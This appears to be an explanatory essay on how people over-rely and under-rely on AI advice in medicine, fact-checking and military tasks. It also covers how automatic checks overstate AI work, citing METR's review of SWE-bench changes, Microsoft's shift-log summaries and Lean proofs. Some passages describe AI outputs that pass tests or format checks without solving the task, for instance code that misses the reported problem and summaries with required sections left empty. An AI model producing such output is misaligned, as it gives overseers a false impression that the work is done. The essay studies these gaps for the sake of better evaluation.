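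AI output can also change how confident a doctor is in a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis itself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they gave various reasons, including that the AI system had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI system more than their first judgment. A study that counts wrong diagnoses would not detect these changes in confidence.

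### Harm from wrong advice and the net effect

Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study. If a system gives wrong advice once in a thousand cases, a trial with six vignettes per doctor will almost never include an error. Researchers who plant errors also know the right answer and can give some doctors good advice and others bad advice about the same patient. When they assign the advice at random, as Qazi and colleagues did, they can be fairly confident that it caused any difference between the groups. The age of the model hardly matters for this purpose, because the errors came from the researchers.

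However, such a trial measures how much worse people do when the advice is wrong, not whether they are better off with the system. Let g be the number of points a doctor gains from correct advice, compared with no advice, and let l be the number lost to wrong advice. If a share q of the advice is wrong, the average effect of having the system is

(1 − q) · g − q · l = g − q · (g + l)

so the system helps as long as q is below g / (g + l).

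Both groups in Qazi's trial received AI advice, so the comparison on an altered vignette estimates the gain doctors missed by not getting correct advice (g) plus the harm they suffered from wrong advice (l). The trial can't separate the two. If g + l is roughly 23 points and correct advice is worth 10 of them, the system helps on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than 43% of cases. If correct advice is worth only 2 points, that limit falls to about 9%.

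The formula also assumes that g and l stay the same when q changes, which is doubtful. People in Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulator checked less if they had never seen the aid fail. Doctors who use a system that is nearly always right may likewise miss a larger share of its errors than doctors in a trial where half the recommendations are wrong. But doctors in a trial also know that no patient will be hurt, which could make them less careful than at work. Planted-error trials are therefore a poor guide to how often errors get through in a hospital, and it is hard to say whether their estimates are too high or too low.

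To find the net effect, researchers have to compare people with and without the system and leave its errors as they are. Qazi's group did this in the earlier trial, with 58 physicians. Those who could consult the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who couldn't, and the two groups took about the same time. The model alone scored higher than either group, but according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed.

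Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit in a similar trial with 50 physicians. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The training in Pakistan might explain the larger benefit there, as might the unaided group's much lower score, which left more room for improvement. The form of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a bare diagnosis or a list of five possibilities produced no clear improvement over working without advice. Doctors did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step, as *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports.

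The largest of these comparisons is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez also reviews. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Some of them may well have missed cancers because the AI system did, as in the eye-tracking study. If so, the additional cancers they found outnumbered the ones they missed for this reason. Skitka's students likewise did better overall with a faulty aid.

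Some doctors also give AI advice too little weight. The pathologists in Rosbach's study were generally reluctant to accept an AI estimate that contradicted their own, whether or not it was correct. In a trial with planted errors, this reluctance would count as a success.

### Correct findings that may not matter

None of these trials tests whether doctors can judge the importance of a correct output. The planted-error trials test whether they catch incorrect ones. A doctor does well by rejecting a false diagnosis or accepting a true one, even if the true one would change nothing for the patient. Qazi's scoring comes closest to measuring importance when it awards points for next steps. But the physicians did not have to say how a test's result would change their plan, so they could get full marks for a medically sensible test that would not affect treatment.

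An AI system can have the same problem despite a good score. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that classifies cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends on plasma cells, which may make up only 1% to 15% of the sample, so the software can classify most cells correctly and still do badly on plasma cells. Gitau argues that a high score shows that the software agrees with a particular group of experts, on average over a particular sample, but not that it is safe to use on patients.

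The additional cancers found in the Swedish trial were real, but nobody yet knows how many of the women were helped by the detection. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and the woman may then undergo surgery or radiotherapy that she didn't need. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference could be chance.

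In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in growths smaller than a centimetre, and the trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them developed cancer.

An experiment on importance would need correct outputs. Researchers could give doctors accurate findings, only some of which should change the treatment, and record which ones they act on. The fictitious ET scan problem is similar, but it involves no AI system and the doctor has to decide before seeing any result.

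## People who give machine advice too little weight

Many people besides the pathologists resist AI output that contradicts their own judgment, and this can be as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

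People show algorithm aversion when they reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgment, despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Under-reliance is broader, because it also covers people who use the advice but give it too little weight.

### Radiologists with an AI system better than most of them

The most detailed evidence of under-reliance comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed the radiologists chest X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. For each abnormality, the AI system gave a probability that it was present, and the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so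 the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

By this measure the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI system did not have, helped a little. The AI predictions helped when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. The harm is strange because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore unhelpful information.

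Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although they and the AI system were looking at the same X-ray. The researchers describe how a radiologist combines the two with this formula:

log(final odds) = b · log(AI factor) + d · log(own odds)

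The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it isn't. The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. An ideal decision-maker has b = d = 1 and works out the AI factor given what they already know. For the radiologists, b was about 0.26 and d was about 0.88.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality, which is odds of 0.25. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%, or odds of 0.43. The AI's prediction is 40%, or odds of 0.67. The AI's odds are 2.67 times the odds for an average patient, and this ratio is the AI factor, taken on its own.

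If the AI's prediction were independent of what the radiologist saw, the correct final odds would be 0.43 × 2.67 = 1.14, a probability of 53%. The radiologist's assessment and the AI's prediction both indicate a higher probability of the abnormality than in an average patient, so together they justify more suspicion than either does alone. A radiologist with the estimated weights instead arrives at 0.43^0.88 × 2.67^0.26 = 0.61, or 38%, because they give the AI too little weight.

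Now suppose that the AI system and the radiologist both reacted to the same faint shadow. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's prediction adds nothing and the right estimate is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence counts the shadow twice and goes up to 38%. Judging by their recommendations, the radiologists considered a missed disease about twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one third. So a patient who would have gone home at 30% comes back for more tests at 38%.

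In this second case, the low weight limits the error, since full weight would have moved the radiologist to 53%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore fix one error and make the other worse.

The AI's prediction can even be evidence in the opposite direction. If the system usually predicts 60% for shadows like this one, a prediction of 40% should make the radiologist less worried. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists who treat the AI as independent would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In the quarter of assessments where their theory predicted a clear benefit, the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In the rest, it increased the error by 3 to 4 points, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

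Even in the two models that allow for the overlap, the weight on the AI is well below 1, at 0.25 and 0.53, and both models fit the data worse. The low weight therefore does not seem to be just a crude but sensible allowance for the overlap. Open distrust does not seem to explain it either, since the radiologists had studied fifty examples of the system's output beforehand and only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI's predictions related to the truth. Either way, they calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

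The formula may not describe everyone. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. People who were nearly certain changed their estimates the most, in percentage points, when the AI disagreed, although the formula predicts that they should hardly change them. They barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed, and two other models fit this pattern better. The pattern appeared whether or not the researchers had told people how accurate the AI was. But everyone saw only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a probability for the particular photograph. The radiologists saw a probability for each abnormality, so the formula may suit them better.

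### Fact-checkers who checked less and still overruled the AI

People can also rely too little on an AI system while putting in less effort because of it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct answer.

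Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But the results differed greatly depending on the AI's probability. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, so they clearly contributed something. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. Yet they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

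These findings are compatible, because a person can trust the AI enough to stop checking and still reject its answer. Effort affects how good the person's own evidence is, while weight is how much that evidence counts relative to the AI's. For example, a participant can glance at a statement that the AI rates as very probably true, get a vague feeling that something is off, and mark it as false. Statements that participants reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time, and this overconfidence was worst among those who had not looked anything up.

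The same kind of formula gives these participants a weight of about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence. For example, in a set of statements of which half are true, a participant might judge from their own evidence that one statement has a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3, while the AI gives it 80%, or 4 to 1. If the two estimates are independent, the correct odds are 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, a probability of 57%, so the participant should choose "true". With the estimated weights, the odds are 4^0.8 × (1/3)^1.6 = 0.52, or 34%, and the participant chooses "false".

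The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight but gave their own hunches far too much, whereas the radiologists mainly gave the AI too little. The researchers estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

The reduced effort did much less harm. It made participants' own evidence slightly less accurate, mostly on statements that the AI rated as very probably false. Spending less time on a statement when the AI is confident can also be reasonable. Despite both habits, participants did better with the AI. In a second round of the experiment, the same people were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's probabilities and 68.9% of the time when they didn't.

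Under-reliance does more harm as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky considered GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. They estimated that people would be right only 83.0% of the time if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. This is a projection, and people might learn to defer to a system that is right so often. If they didn't, having a person make the final decision would add more errors than it removed.

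### Advice that agrees with what people already believe

An average weight can also hide that people rely on the same system heavily in some cases and hardly at all in others. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers chose between two locations to help fence off the area, with advice from a mock AI system that predicted the offenders' escape routes. They trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition. Explaining the advice did not make them trust it more.

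An officer who agrees with the advice would probably have chosen the same location without it, so following it is weak evidence that the AI influenced the choice. The officers' lower trust in advice that contradicted them is more informative. If they use the system only when it agrees with them, it can make them more confident but can't correct their mistakes.

Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of general automation bias. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect, called selective adherence, was about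 as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice.

An organisation that measured only how often its staff followed the algorithm might miss selective adherence. Staff could be rejecting about the right amount of advice overall, but in the wrong people's cases. Selective adherence combines over-reliance and under-reliance, so a general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not remove it.

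The people judging ages from photographs seem to have done the opposite of the police officers, since they revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a strong one. But a large change in belief doesn't always change a decision. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability that the person in a photograph is 21 or older from 5% to 30% still thinks that person is probably under 21.

### West Point cadets and the public

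Military officers are an obvious concern because they may have to act on a machine's advice within seconds. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public participants had all attended university and were no older than 25. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

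The cadets switched in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. (Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 14% and 23% without explaining why they differ from the first pair, but the cadets switched less by either count.) The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advice.

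In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, and that whatever protects the cadets from automation bias does not reduce their algorithm aversion.

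The rates for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce only about 524 trials, including those in which the AI agreed. If the 516 include trials in which the cadet's first answer was already correct, many of these "rejections" came from people who had no reason to change their answer. The difference in accepting wrong advice is more reliable, because that measure includes only people who switched.

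It is less clear that military training explains this difference. The cadets did much better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, so they had less need for advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became common in between. The experiment also couldn't test omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

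### When people over-rely and when they under-rely

The right weight depends on how good the advice is, so the same behaviour can be over-reliance in one experiment and under-reliance in another. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time, so any weight on it was too much. Among people who believed the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse, as did the workers who checked emissions figures. With an AI system as good as the radiologists', those with more positive attitudes might well have done better. Trials with planted errors are likewise designed to detect over-reliance.

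*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) identifies the type of task and the level of automation as signs of whether over-reliance or under-reliance will dominate, and cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. The flight-simulator students were doing several things at once and often had no view of their own that the aid could contradict. The radiologists, who under-relied, judged one patient at a time with no time limit. But the West Point participants had at most ten seconds to look at an aircraft and still seldom switched to a wrong answer, so time pressure alone doesn't determine whether people over-rely or under-rely.

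Displaying the AI's confidence helps some people. The cadets responded to a description of how well tested the adviser was, and the fact-checkers did just as well with three levels of probability as with exact ones. But the radiologists saw exact probabilities, and uncertain predictions still misled them. An interface can show that a prediction is uncertain, but users also need to know how much of the evidence behind it they have already counted.

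The studies agree least about expertise. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. Their suggestion is a guess based on two experiments with very different tasks. Among the radiologists, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from using AI. According to a 2026 analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, those who judged their own accuracy better gained more.

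Experience with a particular system should eventually correct too much or too little trust in it, but people learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw an AI succeed and fail at tasks such as grammar and travel questions. They revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Someone who starts out trusting a system too much or too little will therefore need to see more of its results than should be necessary to correct the error.

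## Code and data outputs that pass automatic checks

The pilots and doctors in these experiments received advice that was sometimes wrong. People can also conclude too much from an automatic software check that is always right. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a direct measurement of this problem. It asked maintainers, the people who look after open-source software and decide which changes to accept, to review code from AI models. Most of the code had already passed automatic tests.

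### How the tests grade a change

The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies long used to measure how well their models program. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer later fixed the problem through a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review and can merge into the official code. The AI model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

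The automatic grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. One set comes from the developer's pull request. These tests fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code. The other tests pass before and after the developer's fix, so if one fails, the model's change has broken something that used to work. A change has to pass every test in both sets.

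In one task, a function in a mathematics library crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The new test calls the function with the same expression and compares the output with the right answer. A change that passes this test without breaking any older ones counts as a solution, even if the code is clumsy.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks to select 500. Three developers looked at each task, mainly to see whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could also report tests that were easy to cheat. They did not assess whether a change that passed the tests would be good enough for the project to use.

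### The maintainers' reviews and the human baseline

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to see whether the tests were rejecting good code.

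The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, much as they would in their normal work, and gave their main reason for any revisions. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automatic grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the models to write any.

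The maintainers therefore knew which changes had passed and still rejected most of them. This is some evidence that experts can avoid reading too much into a pass. But METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, and few people who approve AI output at work have such good reasons to be thorough.

To give the rejection rate a baseline, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. It needed one because maintainers disagree about style, and these ones were reviewing old problems without their usual tools. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Most of the rejected ones must have been close, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable.

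METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34% of the tasks, its scaled score was 34 / 0.68 = 50%, or half as good as the human changes. The test scores needed no scaling, because all the human changes pass the tests. (An organisation could calibrate its own reviewers in the same way, by resubmitting work it has already accepted.)

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their unscaled acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their scaled ones. Scaling divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, so if m is the average unscaled rate, then m / 0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, and m is about 22.7%.

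| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 32 |
| AI changes, unscaled | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 |
| AI changes, scaled to the human baseline | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 |

The models don't account for the whole 35-point drop, because the human changes lost 32 points in the same reviews. If the AI changes that passed the tests had been as good as the human ones, the maintainers would have accepted changes for about 39% of the tasks (68% of 57.6%), rather than the 23% they did accept.

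METR reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. The averages in the table suggest a slightly lower figure of about 42%, since maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing AI changes, which is 58% of the rate for human-written changes.

The baseline comes from only 47 reviews, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in it. By the usual formula, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the scaled gap between 16 and 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognised human changes already in their project, which would have raised the baseline and made the gap look larger than it is.

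METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scaled scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap either.

### Why maintainers rejected passing code

The maintainers rejected some changes for having bugs or not fixing the reported problem, and others for breaking code elsewhere in the project. In many cases they objected to the quality of the code, which might be long-winded or ignore the project's conventions.

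The types of failure varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would earlier have failed the tests passed, and maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

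Tests can work correctly and still pass a change that doesn't solve the problem, because they omit a case that matters. Someone can add that case. Code quality is harder to test for, because the tests only check what the code does. Both gaps are failures of fidelity, since the declared criteria didn't cover everything the maintainers wanted.

METR warns against concluding from a benchmark score of 60% that a model can resolve 60% of real problems, though it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. It doesn't conclude from the headline figure that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, because it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The study is also not a fair contest between models and human developers, because the models had a single attempt, whereas developers usually get comments and revise their work.

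Assuming that maintainers would accept code because it passes tests can distort forecasts. METR estimated how long a task could take a human before a model's success rate on it fell to half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. METR is more confident in the direction of this difference than in the exact times. It is less confident still in its finding that test scores rose faster from year to year than acceptance rates, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the best models of their time.

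The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the project and how much to the maintainer.

Another weakness in METR's calculation is that it counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected. In the side check, the tests had rejected valid code for only one of 27 problems, but METR had not chosen these cases at random. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a developer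 who solved the problem but chose another name would fail.

If maintainers would have accepted many of these failed changes, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. The finding about passing changes would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the failed ones.

METR had found a similar pattern in August 2025, in a smaller comparison with harder tasks. In the *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers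 had spent on the whole task.

The later study is better evidence because it used real maintainers who didn't know who had written the code. METR also set a more lenient standard by telling these maintainers to ignore inadequate tests, a fault in all four passing changes in the earlier comparison.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's comparison with models released in 2026, and SWE-bench Verified is now of little use for doing so. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February, partly because models had seen some of the solutions during training. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models.

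Newer benchmarks are designed to include what maintainers care about. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Opus 5 therefore scored 97% on the older benchmark and 35% on this one within a few months. The tasks are different, so the 62-point difference is not comparable to METR's gap, but the older score is clearly a poor predictor of the newer one.

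Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a more detailed attempt in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks in their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails one. Such a change scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

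In one task, the model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function only for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. A test that compares the printed text can't catch this problem, which the maintainer had made a blocker.

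Claude Opus 4.8 led the June version of Cognition's FrontierCode with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Changes that clear every blocker can still lose points for minor faults, so the share that do so must be at least as high as the score. Cognition also chose hard tasks with short prompts and expected models to work out unstated requirements, such as fixing the same bug in a second place.

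The scores show that strong 2026 models still often missed requirements that maintainers consider essential, but the scores don't measure how often a passing change on an ordinary task would fail a maintainer's review today. The maintainers' written criteria are also a check, though a more faithful one than a set of tests.

### Valid summaries with missing sections

In the prototype described in Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), the gap between meeting declared criteria and being important was as large as it could be. A language model summarised shift logs, which workers write to record what happened during a shift. The summaries were for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and the audit trail.

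The model wrote its summaries in JSON, a common format for storing data in labelled fields. A program can check whether text is valid JSON from its punctuation and structure, without checking that the fields contain what they should. Every summary passed this check, but none met the project's declared criteria, called the data contract, which required certain sections to be present and filled in. The model had left some sections out and others empty.

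An incoming crew that opened one of these summaries would have seen no events and no pending tasks, as after a quiet shift, which is how omission errors start. According to Microsoft, a stakeholder could read the summaries and accept them. The engineers found that content was missing only when they ran a second check for it.

They then checked whether each field's value was already in the log. Over half the fields had values that were, including the times of events and the severity that the operator had assigned. Ordinary software now copied those values, and the model only made decisions that needed interpretation, such as which section an entry belonged in. In a test on 15 artificial logs, 47% of the summaries met the contract.

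All the failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so some required sections had no content. The engineers changed the system to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This let readers distinguish a section with nothing to report from one the system had failed to fill. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%.

A check that every output passes can't help anyone choose between outputs. The useless first version and the last version both scored 100% on the format check, so anyone who looked only at that check would have missed the whole improvement.

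The final 100% is also easy to misread. When the model returns no follow-up tasks, the system records how much material it reviewed and that it identified none. This entry is accurate and satisfies the contract even if the model overlooked a task, because the contract check doesn't distinguish an overlooked task from a shift that had none. If the model did overlook one, a crew that reads "none identified" as "none exist" will make an omission error even with a complete summary in front of them.

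Microsoft's evidence does not show that the summaries are useful. The logs were artificial, and the engineers had not compared the fields they chose with what experts in the work expected or tested the summaries with a crew.

Checks on code and on shift summaries both come in layers, and each layer leaves something for the next.

| Layer | Shift summary | Code change |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The text is valid JSON | The code builds and meets the style rules |
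| Required content | Every required section has an entry | The change passes the tests |
| Usefulness | The next crew learns what it needs to know | A maintainer would merge the change |

A result usually has to pass the lower layers to be useful, which is probably why passing one feels like progress towards the next. How much progress it represents has to be measured. In METR's study, a change that passed the tests had about a 39% chance of being accepted, and in Microsoft's prototype, a summary in valid JSON had no chance of meeting the contract. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct without showing that the theorem is worth having.

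Neither case measures how often people mistake one layer for another. METR's maintainers mostly didn't make that mistake, and Microsoft's remark about the nodding stakeholder is an anecdote. But the lower layers are easy to check and to report as percentages, so those percentages are often the only ones available.

### Merging and importance

When maintainers merge a change, they judge that it works well enough and won't be a nuisance to maintain. This comes close to judging its importance, since a maintainer can refuse a change that nobody needs, but the two judgments are different. A maintainer may merge a corrected typo on a page that hardly anyone reads, and send back a clumsy fix for a bug that affects thousands of people.

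METR's study separates meeting declared criteria from being important unusually well. The projects had fixed all 95 problems long before, so an accepted AI change would have made no difference to anyone's software. The maintainers could still judge whether it was good enough to merge.

In everyday projects, a merge may not mean that anyone carefully judged the code fit for use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. This is far above the acceptance rate in METR's study, but the tasks and standards vary a great deal. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that most pull requests from AI agents get no human review.

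Qi and colleagues studied changes that were supposed to make software faster. A test that checks for correct output doesn't measure speed, so someone has to time the program before and after the change. They reran 30 merged changes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample included only changes that altered a test, so the proportions may differ for other merged changes.

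Projects accepted roughly a third of changes from agents with little or no history of success there, compared with 70% from agents with a strong one. Changes that came with tests were accepted no more often than those without.

In one merged change to Cal.com, a scheduling service, the agent reported cutting a slow function's running time from 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Within three minutes, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the accompanying test, and the project merged the change about an hour after the agent submitted it. Nobody reported timing the function again. Even if the speed-up was real, its importance depends on how many customers have calendars with hundreds of date ranges, which is when the function was slow.

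## AI-written proofs: correctness, intended meaning and importance

A test suite can miss a bug because it tries only some inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every case. A program that checks proofs can therefore be far more reliable than one that runs tests, which gives people unusually good reasons to trust automatic checks in mathematics. They can still be wrong, mostly about what a proof establishes and whether the result is important.

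### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But someone had to write that statement in code, and the kernel can't check whether it means the same as the theorem in the accompanying paper, or whether the theorem is important.

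In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a small mistake. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's code instead uses the natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

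A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then passes. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), Kim Morrison points out an Olympiad problem whose formal version used the wrong square root function, one that returns only whole numbers, so the root of 8 is 2. Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of the problem, because it would have been a valid proof of the formal version.

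Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about an AI-written proof labelled "checked in Lean". Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other one? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself? People can mostly answer the last three with software, but the first usually needs a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

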